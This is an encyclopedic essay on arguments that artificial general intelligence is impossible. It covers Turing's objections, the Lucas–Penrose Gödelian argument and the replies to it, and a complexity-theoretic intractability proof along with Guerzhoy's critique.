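# Is artificial general intelligence impossible? The arguments, and the charge that they rest on human pride

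## What is said to be impossible, and the case for possibility

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Since 1950, some philosophers, mathematicians, biologists and cognitive scientists have argued that nobody could ever build one. Their opponents reply that human thought differs only in degree from that of other animals, that it grew as the brain grew, and that claims of impossibility come from wounded pride rather than evidence.

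*What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) credits the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with popularising the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2007, to distinguish a system that can solve problems in any field from "narrow" programs such as chess players. The debate over machine intelligence is older, and usually starts from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). Alan Turing, who had worked out much of the theory of the digital computer in the 1930s, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether a digital computer could play well enough to fool the judge.

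### What would count as AGI

Whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible depends largely on which tasks the machine has to do, and how. The most demanding definition requires it to solve every conceivable problem, which no digital computer can do. Turing proved that for each such computer, even one with unlimited memory, there are yes-or-no questions that it will either answer wrongly or never answer. But nobody has shown that humans can answer every question either, and a standard that no human meets is a poor standard of human-level intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reject the demand for perfection on this ground in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, where they claim that AGI already exists. In Johnson's account, they argue that no individual human knows everything or can do every cognitive task.

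If a machine only has to do almost everything humans can do, logic alone no longer settles whether AGI is possible. This standard is still loose because, as Bergmann and Downie observe, it doesn't specify which tasks or which people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires beating people rather than matching them and leaves out abilities that are hard to price. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which would require a robot body. Chen and colleagues see no need for a body and cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. A text-only system could therefore count as AGI by their standard but not by Marcus's.

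A third group of definitions requires the machine to do human tasks in the human way, which makes impossibility easy to establish. If the human way includes growing up in a living body with hunger and fear, no computer qualifies, however well it performs. Turing wanted to keep conditions like this out of his game, and remarked that we do not penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He also saw that the game tended to impose such a condition too, because a machine might do something that deserves the name of thinking and still converse nothing like a person. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it would not matter for any machine that did play well. Failing the game therefore proves little, although success still counts as evidence of intelligence.

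### Four strengths of "impossible"

People who call AGI impossible may also mean different things by "impossible". Something is impossible in principle if logic, mathematics or physical law rules it out, whatever the resources. Turing was asking about possibility in principle when he wrote that his question was "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", not whether the computers of 1950 would.

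Something is impossible in practice if no law forbids it but nobody could obtain the models, data, time or computation it needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) has an example in the truth-table test, which checks whether a formula of elementary logic is always true by listing every combination of true and false for its variables. In principle a clerk could apply the test to any formula, but each extra variable doubles the number of rows. Ten variables need 1,024 rows and sixty need about 10<sup>18</sup>, which would take a clerk about 37 billion years at one row a second. Problems are intractable when the time or computation they need grows unmanageably fast in this way.

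Other claims concern only present methods. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and his co-author Jacob Browning have written that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". They mean large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to answer and act. The claim leaves room for other designs, and LeCun has proposed one meant to learn about the world more as animals and children do. An older example is Ada Lovelace's remark in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything". The physicist Douglas Hartree took her to be describing the machines of her day and left open what later ones might do, and Turing agreed with him.

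The weakest claim is that AGI will not come soon, and a person can hold it while defending AGI's possibility. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued at length that human-level AI is possible and put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Bergmann and Downie report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the combined estimate was a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047. Neither forecast bears on whether logic or physics permits AGI.

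Decades of disappointment are evidence against AGI arriving soon and, to some degree, against the methods people tried, but not against its being possible in principle. Turing thought that much of the disbelief in his own time came from missing this point. People had seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose, and had concluded by induction that machines must be like that. He attributed many of these limits to small storage capacity. A working AGI, on the other hand, would refute all four claims.

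### Intelligence without consciousness

Whether a machine could do what humans do is a separate question from whether it would feel anything while doing so. In *AIs are not people*, Taylor Belrose (2026), a former researcher on the inner workings of AI systems, assumes no limit on how intelligent such systems may become, and thinks only divine intervention would rule out their wiping out humanity and colonising galaxies. Belrose nevertheless denies that they could ever be conscious, because programs can be copied, reset and rerun exactly, whereas an organism lives through an irreversible history of its own. This argument is about consciousness and gives no reason to think AGI impossible.

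People still confuse the two questions, partly because of vocabulary. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, but many writers use the phrase to mean AGI. An essay in Aeon argues that even influential critics of AI, including Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, confuse the two questions, and that personhood should be kept separate as well.

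### The standard argument for possibility

The usual case that AGI is possible in principle has three premises:

1. A physical system, the brain at work in a body, produces human intelligence.
2. A computer could reproduce what matters in that system.
3. What matters is the system's organisation and not its material.

It follows that a computer could have human intelligence, and so that AGI is possible. Chalmers defends a related but more ambitious argument. He argues that the brain is a machine, that humans will be able to emulate it before long (by which he means within centuries), and that an emulation of it would be AI. Emulating the brain here means simulating its inner processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He concludes that there will be AI unless disaster, disinclination or deliberate prevention intervenes. The earlier three-premise argument is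 easier to defend because it includes no prediction.

Chalmers supports the first premise with biology. Every organ of the body looks like a complex system of parts that behave and interact according to laws, and the brain seems to be no exception. Anyone who denies this has to say that something beyond ordinary mechanism intervenes in the brain, which usually means accepting some form of dualism, the view that mind is not physical.

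Turing offers an argument for the third. His contemporaries were impressed that computers and nerves both run on electricity, but Babbage's engine would have run on wheels and cards, and with enough storage and time it could have carried out any calculation that an electronic computer can. Electricity therefore cannot be what matters for computing. Extending this to intelligence takes a further step. Belrose mocks the general principle that material is irrelevant by pointing out that nobody builds bridges out of breadsticks. Material matters for a bridge because it has to carry a load, which a simulated bridge cannot do, but a simulated calculation still produces the sum. If intelligence is defined by tasks such as proving, planning and explaining, it looks much more like calculation than like a bridge, and Belrose in fact directs the point at consciousness and moral status. Chalmers makes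 the step from computing to intelligence easier by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone. His conclusion therefore does not establish that such a system would have understanding or experience, although elsewhere in the same work he argues that a system with the right internal structure would have those too.

Copying a brain is only one route to AGI. Turing said that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and offered instead something closer to an engineering estimate. He guessed that a program of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits would be enough for his game. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, about sixty programmers could write it in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. He thought it more sensible to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then teach it. If that can work, building AGI does not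 require a complete account of the brain.

### What computers can simulate

The second premise needs the most care, and its defenders often cite the Church-Turing thesis, which does not support it. The thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing reached independently in the 1930s, is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following fixed rules. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of instructions. The person is assumed to work with pencil and paper through a finite list of exact instructions, and to reach the result in a finite number of steps without needing insight or ingenuity. Several quite different definitions of this kind of calculation turned out to cover the same class of calculations, which logicians regard as strong evidence for the thesis.

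The Church-Turing thesis does not concern brains. Searle once wrote that it follows trivially from the thesis that a digital computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects such inferences because Church and Turing argued about human clerks, and their arguments don't support claims about physical systems in general. A machine that could compute more than any clerk is at least conceivable. It might take a moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, it would complete infinitely many steps in two moments. It could write 0 on an answer square, run a copy of some Turing machine, and change the 0 to 1 if the copy ever halts. After two moments the square would show whether that Turing machine halts, which no Turing machine can work out for every case. Presumably nobody will ever build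 such a device, but that is because of physics, not the Church-Turing thesis.

The second premise therefore depends on a claim about physics, and the physicist David Deutsch proposed one in 1985. His conjecture, which Wikipedia calls the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, is that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch saw that an ordinary Turing machine, which moves in discrete steps, cannot perfectly simulate a system that varies continuously. He proposed using a universal quantum computer instead, but did not prove that it would suffice. It is also unknown whether a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that waves obeying a familiar equation can start from a computable state and go on to behave uncomputably, but nobody knows whether such starting states can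 occur in nature. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that complex systems cannot be modelled mathematically, reject the principle outright.

The possibility argument does not require the full principle, only that a computer can simulate brains closely enough for intelligence. Turing illustrated this with the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict its exact output. But if a judge asked both machines for the value of π, the digital computer could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and the judge would find it very hard to tell the machines apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* doubts that this establishes the general case, and one easy example does not. Still, it means a critic has to show that intelligence depends on some feature of the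 brain that approximation would lose.

### Turing's nine objections as a map

Turing listed nine objections to thinking machines, and they sort fairly well by the premise that each one denies.

| Objection | In one line | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|
| Theological | Thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gives to humans alone. | 1 |
| "Heads in the sand" | Thinking machines would be dreadful, so let us hope that they cannot exist. | None |
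| Mathematical | Every digital computer faces questions it cannot answer, and the human intellect has no such limit. | 2 |
| Consciousness | A machine might write a sonnet, but it would feel nothing and would not know that it had written one. | 3 |
| Various disabilities | No machine will ever be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. | 2 |
| Lady Lovelace's | A machine originates nothing and does only what we know how to order it to do. | 2 |
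| Continuity in the nervous system | Nerves vary smoothly, and a machine that moves in steps cannot mimic them. | 2 |
| Informality of behaviour | No set of rules covers everything a person does, so people are not machines. | 1, or 2 in later versions |
| Extrasensory perception | Telepathy defies known physics, and a computer could not share in it. | 1 |

The sorting is rough in places. Turing suspected that many arguments from disabilities were disguised arguments from consciousness, because when someone describes how a machine could do the thing in question, the critic finds the method too base to count. That reply belongs with the objections to the third premise. The "heads in the sand" objection denies none of the premises and matters mainly to the charge of wounded pride. Turing thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, but few scientists now agree.

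Most of the later literature disputes one of the same three premises. Chalmers reads J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem that humans surpass any machine, as denying that the brain is a mere machine. He reads Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose as denying that a computational machine could emulate human thought, and Landgrebe and Smith belong with them. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block accept that emulation is possible but deny that the emulation would have to have a mind, while those who hold that intelligence requires living tissue dispute the claim that material is irrelevant. Computer scientists who argue that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable can grant all three premises, because their argument is about impossibility in practice.

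Refuting a premise of the case for possibility would not prove AGI impossible. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can capture, and Dreyfus allowed that it may work by processes below the level of symbols and rules. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes. If Chalmers is right, Penrose's argument would rule out AGI on a digital computer but not on other kinds of machine.

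## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that a computer could never match the human mind, even in principle, starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Lucas (1961) concluded from it in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that no machine could be a complete model of the mind. Roger Penrose defended versions of the same argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

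### The theorem

A formal system consists of a precisely defined language, starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are exact enough for a machine to check whether a string of symbols is a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system proves everything, including 0 = 1. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

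Gödel showed how to construct such a statement for the system, here called F. He gave every formula and proof in F its own number, which turned facts about proofs into facts about numbers. Whether proof number y proves formula number x is then a question of arithmetic that a mechanical check can settle.

He also needed a sentence that refers to itself. Consider the formula "F does not prove the sentence that results from putting x into formula number x." This formula has a number, say m. Putting m in place of x gives the sentence "F does not prove the sentence that results from putting m into formula number m." This sentence refers to itself, because it is the result of putting m into formula number m. Logicians call it the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F), and it is true if and only if F does not prove it.

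Suppose F did prove G(F). The proof would have a number, and F contains enough arithmetic to confirm that this number belongs to a proof of G(F). F would therefore also prove that G(F) is false, and would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true.

This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside F. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) explains that ordinary arithmetic proves that G(F) holds if and only if F is consistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G(F) as well. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and several replies to Lucas depend on it.

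### Lucas's argument

Lucas's argument has three premises:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions, so the arithmetical statements that it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it cannot produce G(F) as true.
3. A human mind can see that G(F) is true.

The machine therefore cannot do everything a mind can. The same argument applies to any machine, so Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

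Adding G(F) to the machine's axioms does not solve the problem, because the enlarged machine corresponds to a new system with its own Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove either. Giving the machine a rule for adding Gödel sentences forever does not help. The rule has to be finite, so the machine that follows it still corresponds to a formal system, and that system has a further Gödel sentence that the rule never reaches. Lucas compared this to the whole numbers, where every number has a greater one but no number is greater than all the others. He pictured the dispute as a game in which the mechanist must name one definite machine and stick to it, and Lucas then finds a sentence that the machine cannot prove.

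Turing had considered the mathematical objection eleven years before Lucas's paper appeared. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, he replied that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits. He added that a person who catches out one machine has scored a "petty triumph" over that machine only, and has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior, and that even a trivial difference would show they are not the same. This answers the point about petty triumphs but leaves Turing's first reply standing, because there is a difference only if humans can do what the machine cannot.

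Whiteley's reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* credits Whiteley with the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that he cannot consistently assert it, and so that it is true, but this hardly makes them a different kind of being from Lucas. Being outside a system is sometimes enough to see a truth that the system cannot establish. To refute mechanism, Lucas must show that a mind can see a truth that the system supposedly describing that same mind cannot establish.

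### Whether we know that we are consistent

Premise 3 is the weak point. Gödel's proof establishes only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To get further than F, a person must know independently that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the logician Hartley Rogers both objected to Lucas's argument on the grounds that if a human mind is a consistent formal system, then by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove its own consistency.

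Lucas replied that the second theorem only rules out a proof of consistency inside the system, and that people can argue for consistency informally or from outside. Mathematicians do treat familiar systems this way. Gerhard Gentzen, for instance, proved elementary number theory consistent by using methods that go beyond it. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a proof is only as reliable as the wider methods it uses. It is also hard to see how anyone could step outside the whole of their own reasoning, the way mathematicians step outside elementary arithmetic. Lucas further suggested that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. Perhaps we do, but the assumption could still be false.

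Putnam also suggested that humans might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. Lucas thought this implausible. He regarded people's contradictions as mistakes, since people withdraw them when someone points them out. An inconsistent system would also prove every statement, and people don't believe just anything. One reply to Lucas is that human reasoning may follow a "paraconsistent" logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. Another is that the contradiction may be too hard to find for anyone to have noticed it. Lucas himself noted that naive set theory had seemed to be common sense but turned out to be inconsistent.

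However, the possibility of error is not the most persuasive objection. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, did not rest his case on it, because doing so would concede that no sound formal system could duplicate people's ability to recognise Gödel sentences, and that people have this ability only because their reasoning is unsound. He found this very hard to believe, and preferred to grant that human mathematical reasoning is fundamentally sound, meaning that it leads only to truths once slips are corrected.

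### Whether we could recognise our own system

Paul Benacerraf raised a better objection to Lucas in 1967, which is that the system describing a human mind might be too complicated for a human to understand. To write down a system's Gödel sentence, a person has to know in detail how the system works. Mathematicians can do this for systems that other mathematicians designed to be clear, but a system that captured everything the brain does in mathematics might be as complex as the brain. Lucas answered that he could get help from other mathematicians and from computers. With their help he might well be able to write the sentence down, but he would still have to know that the system was consistent before he could call the sentence true.

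Penrose developed his arguments partly to close this gap. He worked with computations that never halt, meaning that they run for ever without reaching a result. Suppose that mathematicians recognise such computations by following a procedure A. A is sound, which means that, given a program number q and an input n, it halts only if program q never halts when run on n.

Now give A the same number twice, as (n, n). This computation depends only on n, so some program, call it program k, carries it out on input n. Running program k on input k is then the same computation as running A on (k, k). If that computation halted, the soundness of A would imply that program k never halts on k, which is a contradiction. So program k never halts on k, and A fails to detect this. But anyone who knows that A is sound can follow this reasoning to the same conclusion, so A cannot be the whole of that person's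 method.

Penrose inferred that mathematicians do not use any algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this, since it leaves open that they use a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound. Penrose thought that possibility absurd. He argued that a formal system consists of axioms and rules, and that surely we could see that our own axioms are true and our own basic rules are valid. Chalmers answers that a computer simulation of a brain would be more like a huge neural network than a list of axioms and rules. It would take in a statement and eventually output "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but a single rule might then be nearly as complicated as the whole network, and nobody could tell by inspecting it that it was valid.

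Chalmers points out that there would be no contradiction if neuroscientists found the system by studying brains. They would be using perception and instruments, which go beyond the resources of F, and Gödel's theorem only prevents F from establishing its own consistency without outside help.

Penrose (1996) replied that an unrecognisable algorithm of this kind is possible but far-fetched. It would have to deal correctly with questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, which made no difference to the survival of our remote ancestors. He thought it more likely that natural selection had favoured a general capacity for understanding, which happened not to be computational. But a general capacity that was useful for other things and later extended to set theory could just as well be computational. The dispute is then about which evolutionary account is more plausible, and Gödel's theorem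 doesn't settle that.

### The argument from "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to inspect F and find it sound. Chalmers thought it much the more interesting of the two arguments in the book, and Penrose complained that almost all his other critics had missed it. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof available to me. For short, "I am F".
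2. My methods are sound. So if I am F, F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so if I am F, F′ is sound as well.
4. Its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is then true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just worked out, from the assumption that I am F, that G(F′) is true. F′ is supposed to capture everything I can work out from that assumption, so F′ should be able to prove G(F′).
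6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

The complexity of F no longer matters, because if I assume that I am F and am confident in my own methods, it follows that F is sound. Chalmers found no quick refutation, but eventually concluded that the flaw is in step 2. He argued that nobody can know beyond all doubt that their own reasoning is sound, because claiming to know this leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine.

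His proof, which he owed largely to discussions with Daryl McCullough, concerns a reasoner who knows some arithmetic and a few facts about their own beliefs. Whenever the reasoner can establish a statement, they can also establish that they believe it. They know this about themselves, and they know that they draw simple logical inferences. They are also certain that they never believe a contradiction. Gödel's technique produces a sentence S that is true exactly if the reasoner does not believe S. If they believed S, they would also believe that they believed it. But S implies that they do not believe it, so they would believe that too, and their beliefs would be contradictory. The reasoner can follow this argument and concludes, "If I am consistent, I do not believe S." Since they are certain that they are consistent, they conclude that they do not believe S, which means that S is true. So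 they come to believe S, and their beliefs become contradictory.

Penrose blamed his contradiction on the assumption that a formal system captures his reasoning, but this proof derives a similar contradiction without that assumption. Chalmers concluded that our reasoning may well be sound, but that we cannot know this with the certainty Penrose's argument requires.

Penrose answered that the paradox disappears if we allow only statements of the form "this computation never halts". He imagined an ideal reasoner who makes only true assertions of this kind and privately trusts all of them. The sentence S is about belief, so it falls outside the permitted class and produces no contradiction. This shows that some kinds of self-trust are harmless. But the "I am F" argument may not survive the restriction, since "I am F" is not a statement about whether a computation halts, and Penrose granted that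 one might worry about how a formal system could use it.

Logicians who later tried to make the argument precise ran into the same difficulty. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, writes that it seems to use unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which would make its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions either break the reasoning or require further assumptions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, also found that the argument needs a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth itself. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version. It also constructs a sound argument along Penrose's general lines, but describes it as implausible because it exploits a pathological feature.

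Feferman's review is often cited against Penrose, but it does not address the "I am F" argument. It lists technical errors elsewhere in the book, chiefly a confusion between consistency and a stronger property called omega-consistency. Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman agreed that the errors did not by themselves undermine the conclusion. His objections to the case itself were more philosophical. Penrose tended to assume that we know a system to be sound by grasping the abstract objects it describes, including infinite sets. Feferman thought this view of mathematics had few adherents and was not needed to justify confidence in ordinary mathematics. He himself considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, because mathematicians find their proofs by insight and inspiration rather than by mechanical search, but Penrose's argument did not strengthen that conviction.

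### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems about diophantine equations (equations to be solved in whole numbers). He meant problems that no proof the human mind could conceive would settle.

Suppose that everything an idealised human mathematician could ever prove is true, and that some machine proves exactly the same statements. The system F that corresponds to the machine has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which the machine cannot prove. The mathematician therefore cannot prove it either, and cannot disprove it because it is true. Logicians can translate this sentence into the claim that a certain diophantine equation has no solution. So if the mind is such a machine, there is a problem of this kind that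 it cannot solve.

To get from here to Lucas's conclusion, one has to show that no such problem is beyond the human mind, and Gödel's theorem does not show this. Gödel may have believed it, as Lucas later maintained, but he left it out of his stated conclusion. In an introduction to the lecture that Feferman quotes, George Boolos added that it is not obvious what it would mean for a human mind to be a finite machine. In the companion to his paper on Penrose, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), Koellner makes the question definite by comparing everything an idealised mind could prove with everything an idealised machine could prove. Nobody has such a mind, so even a proof that no machine could match it would leave open whether a machine could match an actual mathematician.

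### Whether AGI needs this ability

Even if Lucas is right, his argument would not rule out AGI, which only has to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do. People are never asked to recognise the Gödel sentence of their own formal system. Lucas called the question that defeats the machine "rather niggling", and accepted that engineers might one day build machines that reproduce any particular piece of mental behaviour, or outdo humans at it. He denied only that one machine could reproduce all of them. A machine with this one gap in its arithmetic could still work as a doctor or an engineer. It could also prove new theorems, as AI systems subject to Gödel's theorem did in 2026. It would probably also get through Turing's game because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the judge would need detailed knowledge of the machine's programming to construct the question that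 defeats it.

Most people cannot follow Gödel's proof. D. Coder objected in 1969 that Lucas had therefore shown, at best, that a handful of logicians are not machines. Lucas replied that other people are not machines either, and that this is just more obvious for logicians. This is a reasonable defence of his view of the mind, since nobody thinks logicians have a different kind of mind from other people. But it also means a person can have general intelligence without ever exercising the ability in dispute, so a machine's lack of that ability is a poor reason to deny that it has general intelligence.

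The Gödelian argument still appears in recent work on AGI. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, draws on it, Searle's Chinese Room and much else to argue that current kinds of neural network will never produce AGI at any scale, though the paper also has an appendix against the Gödelian argument. The argument is badly suited to that purpose because Gödel's theorem applies to every consistent program that can do arithmetic, so it cannot show that neural networks are less able to reach AGI than other computer systems.

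Lucas did not rule out artificial minds. Turing had compared the brain to a nuclear pile, in which little happens below a critical size and a great deal above it, and had suggested that a complex enough machine might pass a similar threshold. Lucas thought this sounded implausible but might be true. Such a machine might become unpredictable even in principle, and might get the Gödel question right. He said its builders would then have created a mind, and it would no longer count as a machine in his sense.

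## Proofs that general intelligence cannot be learned or defined

Gödel's theorem limits what a machine can prove. Other mathematical arguments against AGI concern what a machine can learn, or whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea. The most ambitious recent one is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), which claims to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable.

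They grant that human thought is a form of computation and that AGI is therefore possible in principle, but they claim it is impossible in practice. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, Guest says that "we'd run out of natural resources long before we'd even get close".

### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. A string of n binary digits describes the situation, and another string describes the behaviour. In any situation some behaviours are appropriate, meaning that humans might display them, and the rest are not. The authors call Ingenia's problem AI-by-Learning:

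- **Given:** a way of drawing examples from the distribution of human behaviour, and a limit K on the length of the program.
- **Task:** find a program no longer than K that, in newly drawn situations, behaves appropriately more often than chance.

Chance here means picking a behaviour at random. If two of ten possible behaviours are appropriate, chance is 20%. The program has to beat this by a margin that can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed power d. With n = 100 and d = 2, the margin would be 1 in 10,000, so a score of 20.01% would be enough. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its probability of success isn't negligible in the same sense.

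The other conditions also make the task easier than it is in practice. Ingenia's data contain no errors or sampling bias, whereas real engineers train on text scraped from the internet. Ingenia can use any method, including one that nobody has invented yet, and is guaranteed that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, the real problem must be at least as hard.

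### The proof

The proof is a reduction. Computer scientists often prove that a problem is hard by showing that a fast way of solving it would also solve another problem they already know is hard. "Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The known hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each a string of n digits with the label 0 or 1, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even though the two cases are very different.

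Now suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and it returns a program, which we test on fresh examples. We repeat this a reasonable number of times and keep the best program. If that program clearly does better than random guessing, a good short program exists, so the answer is "perfect". If it doesn't, the answer is almost certainly "chance". Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. No fast method can do that, so Ingenia's method cannot exist. This result is called the Ingenia Theorem.

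The last step depends on an assumption. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that arguments of this kind rely on conjectures such as P ≠ NP, which implies that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. Most computer scientists believe these conjectures, but nobody has proved them.

### What "intractable" means here

The number of possible situations doubles with every yes-or-no feature used to describe them, such as whether it is raining or whether someone is speaking. With 20 features there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible situations, and a computer could easily store the right behaviour for each. With 100 features there are about 10<sup>30</sup>, far too many for any computer to list. Ordinary conversation depends on far more than 100 features. Van Rooij gives the example that a remark from fifteen minutes ago, or something a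 friend explained half a lifetime ago, may turn out to matter.

A learner doesn't have to list every situation, because it can look for a short program that covers them. But the number of possible programs also doubles with each extra binary digit of length, and the theorem is that no fast method can reliably find a good one.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI engineers build in the limited time they have must fail even Ingenia's low standard and be wrong in exponentially many situations, whether they use a fast method or cut a slow one short. They call such systems "decoys", and think they seem human-like only because people haven't tested them hard enough. They also reject building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly make the pieces and quickly fit them together, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

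Even if the proof were sound, it would not cover every route to AGI. Ingenia has to reproduce human behaviour, whereas AGI only has to do the tasks. A chess program may beat every human with moves that no human would play, and those moves would count as failures in AI-by-Learning. Ingenia may use any method, but the only information available is the set of examples. Engineers who scanned a brain, or let a machine learn from the results of its own actions, would have other information.

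### Whether human behaviour is a worst case

The main objection is that the theorem isn't really about human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that one symbol is used for two different things. It stands for the distribution of human behaviour when AI-by-Learning is introduced, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. The reduction needs this wider meaning because it gives Ingenia's method arbitrary strings and labels. A method that learned human behaviour well might be useless on those strings, and then there would be no contradiction.

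The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. The result doesn't imply that any particular pattern is hard to learn.

Guerzhoy shows the gap by applying the proof to a different task. If human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition, every step can be repeated unchanged. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. Someone could argue that the network succeeded by luck, so Guerzhoy adds an even simpler task, telling dark images from bright ones by their average brightness. That task is clearly tractable, but the proof would apply to it equally well.

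The 100-feature example shows how much difference structure makes. Suppose the right behaviour depends on just one of the 100 features, and the learner knows this but not which one. If the features vary at random, each wrong feature will match the right behaviour about half the time. After 20 examples, the chance that any of the 99 wrong features still fits is about 1 in 10,000. So 20 examples are almost always enough to learn the correct behaviour for all 10<sup>30</sup> situations. Human behaviour is much more complicated, but it has structure too. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and their sentences mostly obey grammar.

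This also undermines the claim that the real problem must be at least as hard as Ingenia's. Her task is easier than the real one in several ways, but it is harder in one, because her method must work on every distribution.

The closest they come to an answer is that the distribution isn't completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample it quickly. Guerzhoy notes that both the paper and van Rooij herself treat this restriction as significant. It is natural if human thought is itself a fast computation. But it still allows behaviour produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work out the input from the output, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour is like that. Van Rooij and Guest nevertheless kept to their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

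One might try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is unlearnable, since people can carry out encryption with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy answers that learning the procedure may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps or program code for it. If the data leave out a secret key, the result is impossible to predict, but this failure is hardly interesting because other people could not predict the result either.

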